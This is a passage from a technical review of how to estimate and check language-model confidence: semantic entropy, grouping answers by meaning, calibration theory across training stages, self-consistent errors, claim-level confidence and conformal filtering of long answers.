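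As a replacement, Hoche and colleagues propose an encoder, a small model that turns a question and one answer into an embedding. They trained it on sets of three answers to the same question, two right and one wrong, so that the embeddings of the right answers moved closer together and that of the wrong one moved away. Two answers share a class if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.5. The encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 and cut the time for comparing 20 answers from 1.18 seconds to 0.03. Across semantic entropy and six other scores, it helped in 120 of 126 comparisons.

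The encoder could have learned partly to recognise answers that look right, which would raise the AUROC without improving the grouping. Every set of answers in its training contained two right ones, so it never had to group two matching wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues reply that it also groups matching wrong answers, and none of their test sets appeared in its training.

Some methods use degrees of similarity instead of hard classes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) lists several, including kernel language entropy, which computes an entropy from all the pairwise similarities between answers. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, kernel language entropy averaged about 0.68 and semantic entropy 0.61. With the new encoder, the averages were about 0.76 and 0.73. Switching to the new encoder raised the scores more than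 dropping classes did. Methods without classes also can't give an agreement confidence, because that requires a largest class.

### Predicting the entropy without sampling

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid sampling extra answers when the model is in use. For each training question, they store the model's internal activations from one answer, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They choose the cut-off that best separates the entropies into high and low groups, and train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the group from the activations. Training needs no answer key, and the trained probe needs only one answer, or none, because the activations at the end of the question already carry much of the information.

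This avoids repeated sampling, which takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. On new kinds of questions, the probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right, but not as well as sampling ten answers. A probe requires access to the model's activations, so for most commercial models only the developer can use one. It is also trained on the computed entropies, so if the entailment model put "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" in different groups during training, the probe will tend to predict high entropy for questions like that.

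### How grouping goes wrong

Answers often differ in precision. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, one model sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998 as the date the satellite company BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the strict rule put the two in separate classes and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation. The entropy of the ungrouped strings did not flag it.

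The relaxed rule would merge those two answers, but it creates another problem. Suppose ten answers to "When did the *Titanic* sink?" include four of "April 1912", four of "May 1912" and two of "1912". Under the relaxed rule, "1912" matches both months while the months contradict each other. In other words, the relation is not transitive: A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of a class, so the result depends on the order:

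- If "1912" comes first, both months join it. There is one class, and the entropy is zero.
- If "April 1912" comes first, "1912" joins it and "May 1912" starts a new class. The classes have six and four members, and the entropy is 0.67.
- Under the strict rule there are three classes in any order, of four, four and two, and the entropy is 1.05.

The right grouping depends on what the person wanted to know. Someone who needs only the year has ten answers that agree, and someone who needs the month has a real conflict. Including the question in the comparison helps a little. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder on the answers alone, the AUROC of their best score fell from 0.759 to 0.742, with a drop in all 18 combinations. But "When did the *Titanic* sink?" does not specify a precision, so here even the question leaves the choice open. (Grouping the actions of an agent raises the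 same difficulty, since two different searches may or may not serve the same purpose.)

True equivalence of meaning is transitive, so the strict rule would work with a perfect judge, but real judges make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found their entailment model 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA. Suppose a judge recognises each matching pair with that probability, independently. Ten paraphrases of one answer end up in a single class only if the other nine all match the first, which happens with probability 0.927⁹, or about half the time. On the other half of such questions, the measured entropy would be above zero even though all ten answers mean the same thing.

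Using the verdicts on more pairs of answers can reduce the damage. *HEDGE* merges all answers connected by a chain of two-way entailments, so their order doesn't matter. It also adds a filter for contradictions, because a single false link could otherwise join two large classes. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats each verdict as random, with one probability of a link between answers that match and another between answers that don't. It then applies spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so one wrong verdict matters less.

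That model assumes the judge is equally reliable for every meaning. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead considers a judge that recognises paraphrases of some answers more easily than of others. This changes the theoretical limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the entropy. The hardest cases become those in which several meanings all have substantial probability, whereas with a uniform judge they are close to unanimous.

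Even perfect grouping would leave an error from the small sample. Ten answers may miss some of the meanings that the model would eventually produce, which makes the entropy too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. With $n$ answers in $k$ classes, of which $f_1$ have a single member, the estimated number of classes is

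$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

The Australian example has three classes, one with a single member, so the estimated number of classes is 3 × 10 / 9 = 3.3. A standard entropy correction based on the same idea raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues combine the estimated number of classes with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They treat the entropy of 100 samples as the true value. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the entropy estimated from ten samples fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, depending on the model.

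They also found that the estimated number of classes alone flagged wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, so the entropy calculation looks less essential than it did in 2023. However, their correction assumes that the judge grouped the answers correctly. Missed meanings lower the entropy estimate and false splits raise it, so correcting only for missed meanings can make the estimate less accurate if the judge splits too much.

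### Repeated errors and several correct answers

Grouping cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. Li, Dai and Li took ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. In about 12% of the cases the model got wrong, all ten answers were identical, so semantic entropy was zero. To try to make models vary their answers more when unsure, the researchers fine-tuned them on several wordings of each correct answer. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.80, so most of the gain did not come from the added variety.

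The opposite problem occurs when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 answers, 12 are ibuprofen, 6 are acetaminophen (paracetamol) and 2 are wrong. A new attempt has about a 90% chance of being right, because that chance is the total probability of all the correct classes. Agreement confidence counts only the largest class, which gives 60%, and an answer of acetaminophen would get 30%.

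To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions called MACE. The questions have one, two, four or six correct answers and cover six subjects, such as awards, rivers and political offices. They come from fixed templates, for example "Name one person who received" a given award between two years, and widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent:

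| Correct answers | Accuracy | Agreement confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | −19.7 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | −25.8 |

Agreement confidence fell when the questions became easier, by 15 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by under 6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having learned more of the correct answers, which spreads its responses over more of them. If they are right, the problem will grow as models improve.

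Confidence scores are worse at separating correct from incorrect answers when questions of different kinds are mixed, because low confidence may mean either that the model does not know the answer or that the question has many correct answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 on questions with one correct answer to 0.725 on the full mix, and that of agreement confidence fell from 0.802 to 0.753. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was true gave steadier confidence but a lower AUROC on the mix, 0.667.

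To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the classes above a small threshold instead of taking only the largest. The sum uses the raw probabilities of the sampled strings, because shares of the sample would always add up to one without a threshold. The method's AUROC was 0.767 on the full mix, a modest improvement on 0.753. On questions with one correct answer, it did about as well as agreement confidence. They call this better calibration, but AUROC does not measure whether a sum of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

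A threshold of zero worked equally well, so the method needs no grouping and can just add up the probabilities of the strings. The score is then high when a model concentrates its probability on a few strings, which suits MACE because its answers are short names. Even the probability of one sampled answer did slightly better than semantic entropy on MACE, with 0.809 against 0.789 on questions with one correct answer. In sentence-length answers, the same meaning can be spread over thousands of strings, so a sum over a few samples would again understate the model's confidence.

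The sum also doesn't show which of the concentrated answers are correct. A model that splits its probability evenly between "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" gets the same score as one that splits it evenly between "Sydney" and "Canberra", even though the first model is always right and the second is wrong half the time.

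## Checking whether agreement between answers matches accuracy

If agreement confidence is calibrated, then among questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time. Whether this holds depends on how the developer trained the model and whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Calibration for a choice of classes

Nakkiran and colleagues define the comparison with a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and a generated text $z$ and returns a class, such as all the answers that name Paris. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $z$, then class $k$ has probability

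$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Agreement confidence is the probability of the largest class, $k^*$, which an evaluator estimates from a sample. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr\bigl[B(x,y)=k^* \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr]=c$$

where $y$ is the reference answer.

The definition concerns whether the model's most common answer is right, but a user who asks only once may get a different answer. Calibration also depends on the choice of $B$. For example, a model could be calibrated about the year the *Titanic* sank but overconfident about the month. The definition considers only the largest class because, with many possible classes, nobody could collect enough data to check all the probabilities.

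### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why its confidence in classes of whole answers should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. A base model's (one with pretraining only) top answer might be right on only 60% of the questions where its agreement confidence is 70%. The model could then lower its average loss by scaling down the probability of every string in the top class, so that the class total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and scaling up all other strings so that they total 0.4. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on questions where the top answer is right and fall by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the rest. The average change would be 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023 nats per question. The model needs no new facts to do this, since it applies the same correction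 to every question at 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated with respect to $B$ exactly when no correction of this kind can lower its loss. The result holds for any model and any $B$, and a second version covers nearly calibrated models.

The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any reduction in loss that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem shows that if small networks can represent the corrections, then applying them would barely reduce the loss of slightly larger networks already trained to their lowest possible loss. This supports the assumption only partially, because real training may not reach that minimum.

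A correction is easy for a language model to compute if it knows, for each possible next token, the probability $g$ that the finished answer will fall in the top class. It needs $g$ because it cannot rescale whole strings and has to change the probabilities of single tokens. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it may have to start with the first token, which might be "The" or "It's". In the example, the correction multiplies the probability of each possible next token by $1 - g + 0.64g$ and then rescales. A token that commits the model to the top class loses about a third of its weight relative to a token that rules the class out. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from the values of $g$, so the model could represent the correction. They conjecture that it would also learn the correction in training.

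Finding $g$ requires predicting what the model will answer, but not knowing the correct answer. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

The argument strictly applies only to questions like those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining is broad enough to cover ordinary test sets, but they exempt TruthfulQA because its questions target common misconceptions. Limiting the theory in this way makes it harder to refute, since any set of questions that seems to contradict it could be unlike the training data.

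### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the deliberately difficult SimpleQA). For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. Depending on the prompt, the model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. They measured miscalibration with a smoothed form of ECE.

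| Setting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering at once | Calibrated | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Instruction-tuned model | Calibration can break | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Reasoning step by step, on mathematics | Calibration can break | Base models underconfident; tuned models underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set |

The result in the top row is the most impressive. It held for models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated. The other two rows are weaker evidence for the theory, because it allows miscalibration in those settings but does not require it.

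Reasoning base models are underconfident partly because accuracy is measured on the most common answer instead of a single attempt. Suppose 30 of 50 worked solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones. Agreement confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. If this happened on every question, accuracy would be 100% and the signed gap would be −40 percentage points, even though 60% would be the correct forecast for one new attempt.

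The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. On GSM8K, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to predict a base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. For a reasoning model, the adapter has to predict the result of the reasoning without doing any of it. The test covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer. Models were well calibrated where the adapter predicted the distribution well and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which included the step-by-step settings and the smallest model when it wrote full sentences. This fits the theory, but it rests on 15 points from one family of models and one set of problems.

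### Post-training and temperature

To separate the stages of post-training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and a fine-tuned version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This matches the theory, because supervised fine-tuning, unlike DPO, uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

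Other comparisons give mixed results for supervised fine-tuning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that it cut ECE to about 7% on commonsense questions and 4% on content moderation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, gave 3% better accuracy on average but left most confidences near 1, where they had been in the starting model. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning significantly degraded calibration in several open models, and they attribute this partly to supervised fine-tuning. A proper loss rewards calibration on the training data, but a model that overfits a small set of example conversations can still be overconfident on new questions. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar point about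 image classifiers, which developers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on unseen data has begun to rise.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of chance outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. Models trained with GRPO were overconfident, while those trained with PPO and RLOO were well calibrated. GRPO caused overconfidence because it divides the rewards for a group of answers by their standard deviation, and removing that step fixed the problem. The study tested predicted probabilities rather than agreement between answers, but it shows that details of the algorithm can affect calibration. Developers can also train for agreement that tracks accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for this to the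 usual reward for correct answers.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, conclude from the good calibration of base models that "we just need to stop destroying it." That seems too optimistic for models that reason, because base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they worked step by step, even without post-training.

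Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which doesn't affect the information stored in the model. If a model gives two one-token answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, raising agreement on the first answer from 70% to 84%. Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperatures 1 and 0.5, the two settings used in earlier work on semantic entropy. At both temperatures, the models were poorly calibrated on questions they had to answer from memory. They were already well calibrated when given a passage containing the answer.

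Fitting a single temperature on questions with known answers improved calibration and usually discrimination. For Qwen2.5-7B on the questions with passages, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.57 at temperature 1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature. More elaborate methods, such as fitting a separate temperature for each token, did less well. Lamb and colleagues suggest that these methods overfit to filler words. Drawing more samples also improved calibration, but going beyond about ten per question helped little.

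### The bias in counting from one sample

An evaluator can only estimate class probabilities from shares of a sample. The usual method picks the most common answer and reports its share of the same sample, which overstates agreement. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and the evaluator draws two samples, they match half the time, for a share of 1, and differ half the time, for a share of 0.5. The expected share is therefore 0.75, although each answer has a probability of only 0.5. The same bias occurs in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the value.

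In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) include a correction in their Sem-ECE method. They pick the answer from one block of samples and measure its share in a separate block. With two equally likely answers, the measured share averages the correct value of 0.5.

The held-out share is an unbiased estimate for the answer picked, but that answer may not be the model's true favourite. If it isn't, its probability is lower than the one the evaluator wanted, so held-out estimates of the top probability are too low on average. Suppose the two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4:

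| Samples used to pick the answer | Expected share in the same sample | Expected held-out share | True top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With three samples, the held-out method has a much smaller error. With 25, both errors are small, but the held-out method's is slightly larger. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that, for large samples, the held-out bias is smaller only when the top two answers are nearly tied. With 50 samples and two possible answers, "nearly tied" means their probabilities differ by less than about 0.09.

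In Wang, Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the held-out method had a lower ECE than the ordinary method for every model on every test. But the models were overconfident, so any method that lowers confidence also lowers ECE, whether or not it brings the estimate closer to the true value. They acknowledge that, outside near ties, the held-out ECE can be lower than the ordinary one and further from the ECE they would get with unlimited samples. With 50 samples per question, the two differed by only 0.006 to 0.020, which is small compared with the models' miscalibration.

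They also propose using the difference between the two estimates as a sign that a question is difficult. However, the difference only detects near ties between answers, so it would be zero for a question that a model always gets wrong in the same way.

### Five commercial models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested five commercial models available in spring 2026. Besides SimpleQA, they used PopQA, which asks about obscure people, places and works, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. They drew 50 answers to each question, and GPT-5.4 grouped them by meaning. They also had the models state a confidence with every answer and averaged these over the 50. Each cell gives the ECE of held-out agreement, then the ECE of stated confidence:

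| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.79 | 0.31 / 0.46 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 0.35 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.47 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 cases, but was not well calibrated in any. The errors were largest on HLE, where accuracy ranged from 5% for Mistral Large to 21% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that got almost no answers right still tended to give the same answer repeatedly.

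Stated confidence did better than agreement for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, and by about a thousandth for Mistral Large on PopQA. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean agreement of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference, 0.353, equals its ECE for same-sample agreement to three decimal places, so the whole error was overconfidence. Its stated confidence was lower than its agreement. Wang, Xiao and colleagues say that the stated confidence just happened to be closer to the accuracy, and that agreement is still useful as an outside check. But the two measures also nearly tied for this model on HLE, so the results give little reason to prefer agreement for Claude Opus 4.6, especially as it takes many times as much compute.

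The comparison is also somewhat biased against stated confidence. When the researchers could not extract a confidence from a response, they counted it as 100%, which raises the error of an overconfident model. The PopQA result for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on 499 questions, about a quarter as many as for the other models.

### Errors that repeat

Agreement measures only consistency, so even unlimited samples can't reveal a mistake that a model keeps repeating. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model had the same overall accuracy but gave less consistent answers, and was better calibrated. The 48% figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests without recording which version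 of each model they used. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for options in certain positions, and free-text questions have no options.

Taking a majority vote can make such errors more common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong one.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's default answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all match its meaning. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So as models improve, checking whether their answers agree may miss a growing share of the remaining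 errors.

They also measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations, trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

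Semantic entropy fails largely by definition, because no correct answer can have lower entropy than an error on which all the samples agree. The other two rows are more informative because neither method compares samples, yet both did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors therefore also look more like correct answers in the model's own judgment and activations.

Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, across five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those are identical, the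 chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

With reasoning on, the chance was higher in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The model also gets fewer and harder problems wrong with reasoning on, which alone could have caused the difference. But the result held in all nine comparisons with enough problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

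This is compatible with the scattered answers that Nakkiran and colleagues found in reasoning base models. They looked at all the answers, mostly to problems where the most common answer was right, while Althoubi looked only at wrong answers from post-trained models.

Althoubi also found that reasoning had a large benefit, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14% on average. Users of a reasoning model therefore see fewer errors, but agreement is less useful for detecting those that remain. Reasoning can make other signals misleading too. In the smaller model, a high probability for the final answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on.

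A second model can catch some errors that checking for agreement misses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They fed each answer to a second model, trained a classifier on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original classifier's. For classifiers trained on the other set of questions, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Even second models with 3 billion parameters helped, though larger ones helped more. The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models, and the check could still miss a misconception that both models learned from the same texts.

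## Confidence in long answers made of many claims

A report or an essay can make dozens of claims, and a reader learns little from a single probability for the whole text. If a text makes 30 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21%. At 90% per claim, it falls to 4%. A well-calibrated model would have to assign very low confidence to almost every long answer, and the reader still wouldn't know which sentences to check.

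Errors in real answers are less evenly spread than independent errors would be. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. Its responses made about nine claims each, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The 22.0% leaves out minor errors, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from errors clustering in the same responses.

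Researchers therefore measure confidence claim by claim, which can change how well calibrated a model appears. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models and found that those that looked well calibrated on whole responses were poorly calibrated on single claims.

### Splitting, scoring and checking

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure in which a language model first splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone. Splitting loses information, so *VeriFact* (2025) adds a second pass to look for incomplete or missing facts.

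Each claim then needs a confidence, which can come from three places:

- **Resampling.** The evaluator draws more answers to the same question and counts the share that contain the claim.
- **Asking.** The model states how confident it is in the claim.
- **Internal signals.** The evaluator takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the claim's tokens, or trains a classifier on the model's activations.

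Abbasli and colleagues take a weighted average of the resampling score and one of the other two. Resampling has a problem with long answers that it doesn't have with short ones, because a long answer can leave out a fact without disputing it. A true but minor detail may appear in only one answer out of ten and score 0.1. Lowering a claim's score only when other answers contradict it avoids this, but gives full confidence to an invented detail that no other answer mentions.

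Next, someone has to check the claims, usually by having a model compare them with Wikipedia or search results. Some claims can't be settled. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited 100 claims from biographies and found 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 with too little evidence either way. Mean confidence was 0.919 on the supported claims and 0.830 on the contradicted ones. Without the 12 unsettled claims, accuracy was 94% and mean confidence 91%, so the model was slightly underconfident. If the 12 counted as wrong, accuracy would be 83%, and the model would be overconfident unless it had given those claims a mean confidence below about 0.21. (The AUROC of 0.884 is also shaky, since it rests on five false claims.)

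Finally, the evaluator pools the claims from many answers and computes ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Long answers then count for more than short ones. Claims from one answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so 500 biographies with 30 claims each are weaker evidence than 15,000 separate questions.

### Four claims about a bridge

Suppose a model writes, "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge that opened in 1890. Its designer was Thomas Bouch, whose Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879." The evaluator splits this into four claims and samples ten more answers from the model. The counts are invented.

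| Claim | Answers containing it | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge | 10 | 1.0 | right | 0.00 |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 | 9 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge | 6 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| Bouch's Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879 | 8 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |

(John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge.) Mean confidence is 0.825 and accuracy is 0.75, so the signed gap is +0.075. The Brier score is 0.10, and the AUROC is 1 because the wrong claim has the lowest confidence. Four claims are far too few to show whether the model is calibrated, but a reader who checked the lowest-confidence claim first would find the error.

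If the four confidences are correct probabilities, the chance that the whole paragraph is right can't exceed the lowest, 0.6. It also can't be below 0.3, which is one minus the sum of the four error probabilities. If the claims are independent, the chance is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43. Some studies summarise a response by its mean confidence, but the mean here is 0.825, which is well above 0.6 and so a poor estimate of the chance that the paragraph has no errors.

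### How well calibrated are the claims?

Abbasli and colleagues found mixed results. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for answer probabilities with a fitted temperature, but it had a lower AUROC (0.62 compared with 0.77) and a worse Brier score. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for the fitted temperature, because GPT-4o confidently repeated false claims based on misconceptions in the questions. Cross-examination, in which a model questions an answer to look for contradictions, reduced the ECE to 0.112.

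Training can raise the accuracy of claims without improving the confidence attached to them. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) taught a model to write a list of claims with a probability for each. On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual requests, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. Even after training, AUROC was low enough on both tasks that a reader would have to check many true claims to find the false ones.

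### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

An alternative is to remove the doubtful claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to do this with a guarantee, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The method needs a calibration set of questions whose answers people have checked claim by claim.

1. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring at or above it is true. In the bridge example this is just above 0.6, which removes Bouch as the designer and keeps the other three claims.
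2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. With $n$ calibration answers, sort their thresholds and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. For 50 answers and α = 0.1, this is the 46th.
3. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this threshold and join the rest into a text.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

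It assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning roughly that it could have been any one of them. The new answer's threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when all the thresholds are ranked together. The chance that it is no higher than the 46th calibration threshold is 46/51, or 90.2%. The argument works for any scoring method, even random numbers, but a poor method deletes more true claims to reach the same target.

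The guarantee is an average over questions, so 90% of answers can be error-free overall even if the share is 99% for famous people and 60% for obscure ones. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset's 50 questions in half, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

They tested the method on GPT-4 with scores from resampling. Under a third of its original biographies were free of errors, and raising this to 80% meant deleting about half the claims. For ordinary search queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from 78% to 93%. One biography, of the Romanian historian Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, shrank to his years of birth and death, his home region and the words "political activist".

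If a filter removes every claim from an answer, that answer counts as error-free. When this happens to 40% of answers, only 83% of the others have to be error-free to reach a 90% target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of answers that keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text still answers the question. At high targets, the filter often left little or nothing, even though the models had a reference text containing the answer.

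They also tested cases where the assumption fails. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones lowered that share sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. Anyone using this method should therefore collect new calibration data whenever the model or the kind of question changes.

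### Claims that depend on one another

In a worked solution, steps depend on earlier ones, so deleting claims individually can remove a step that a later one needs. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a filter that removes the second step and keeps the third, which refers to it. Each remaining step is true, but a reader can't follow the third.

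A stricter standard requires every step to follow from the steps kept before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims each claim relies on. The filter then keeps a claim only along with all the claims it relies on, and sets its threshold as before. On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers met this standard, while at least 80% of the claims were kept. Filtering without the graph missed the target. The guarantee now also depends on GPT-4o drawing the graph well enough, which nobody can enforce.

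Dependence between claims also affects the probability that a whole answer is correct. Suppose a model writes a biography that gives a person's year of birth and their age when they won a prize, each with 80% confidence. If the model calculated the age from the year, the two are probably right or wrong together, and the chance that both are right is close to 80%. Multiplying the confidences would give 64%.

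### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

Most people read a report to answer a question of their own. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if that reader, relying on the model's text, makes calibrated forecasts about related questions.

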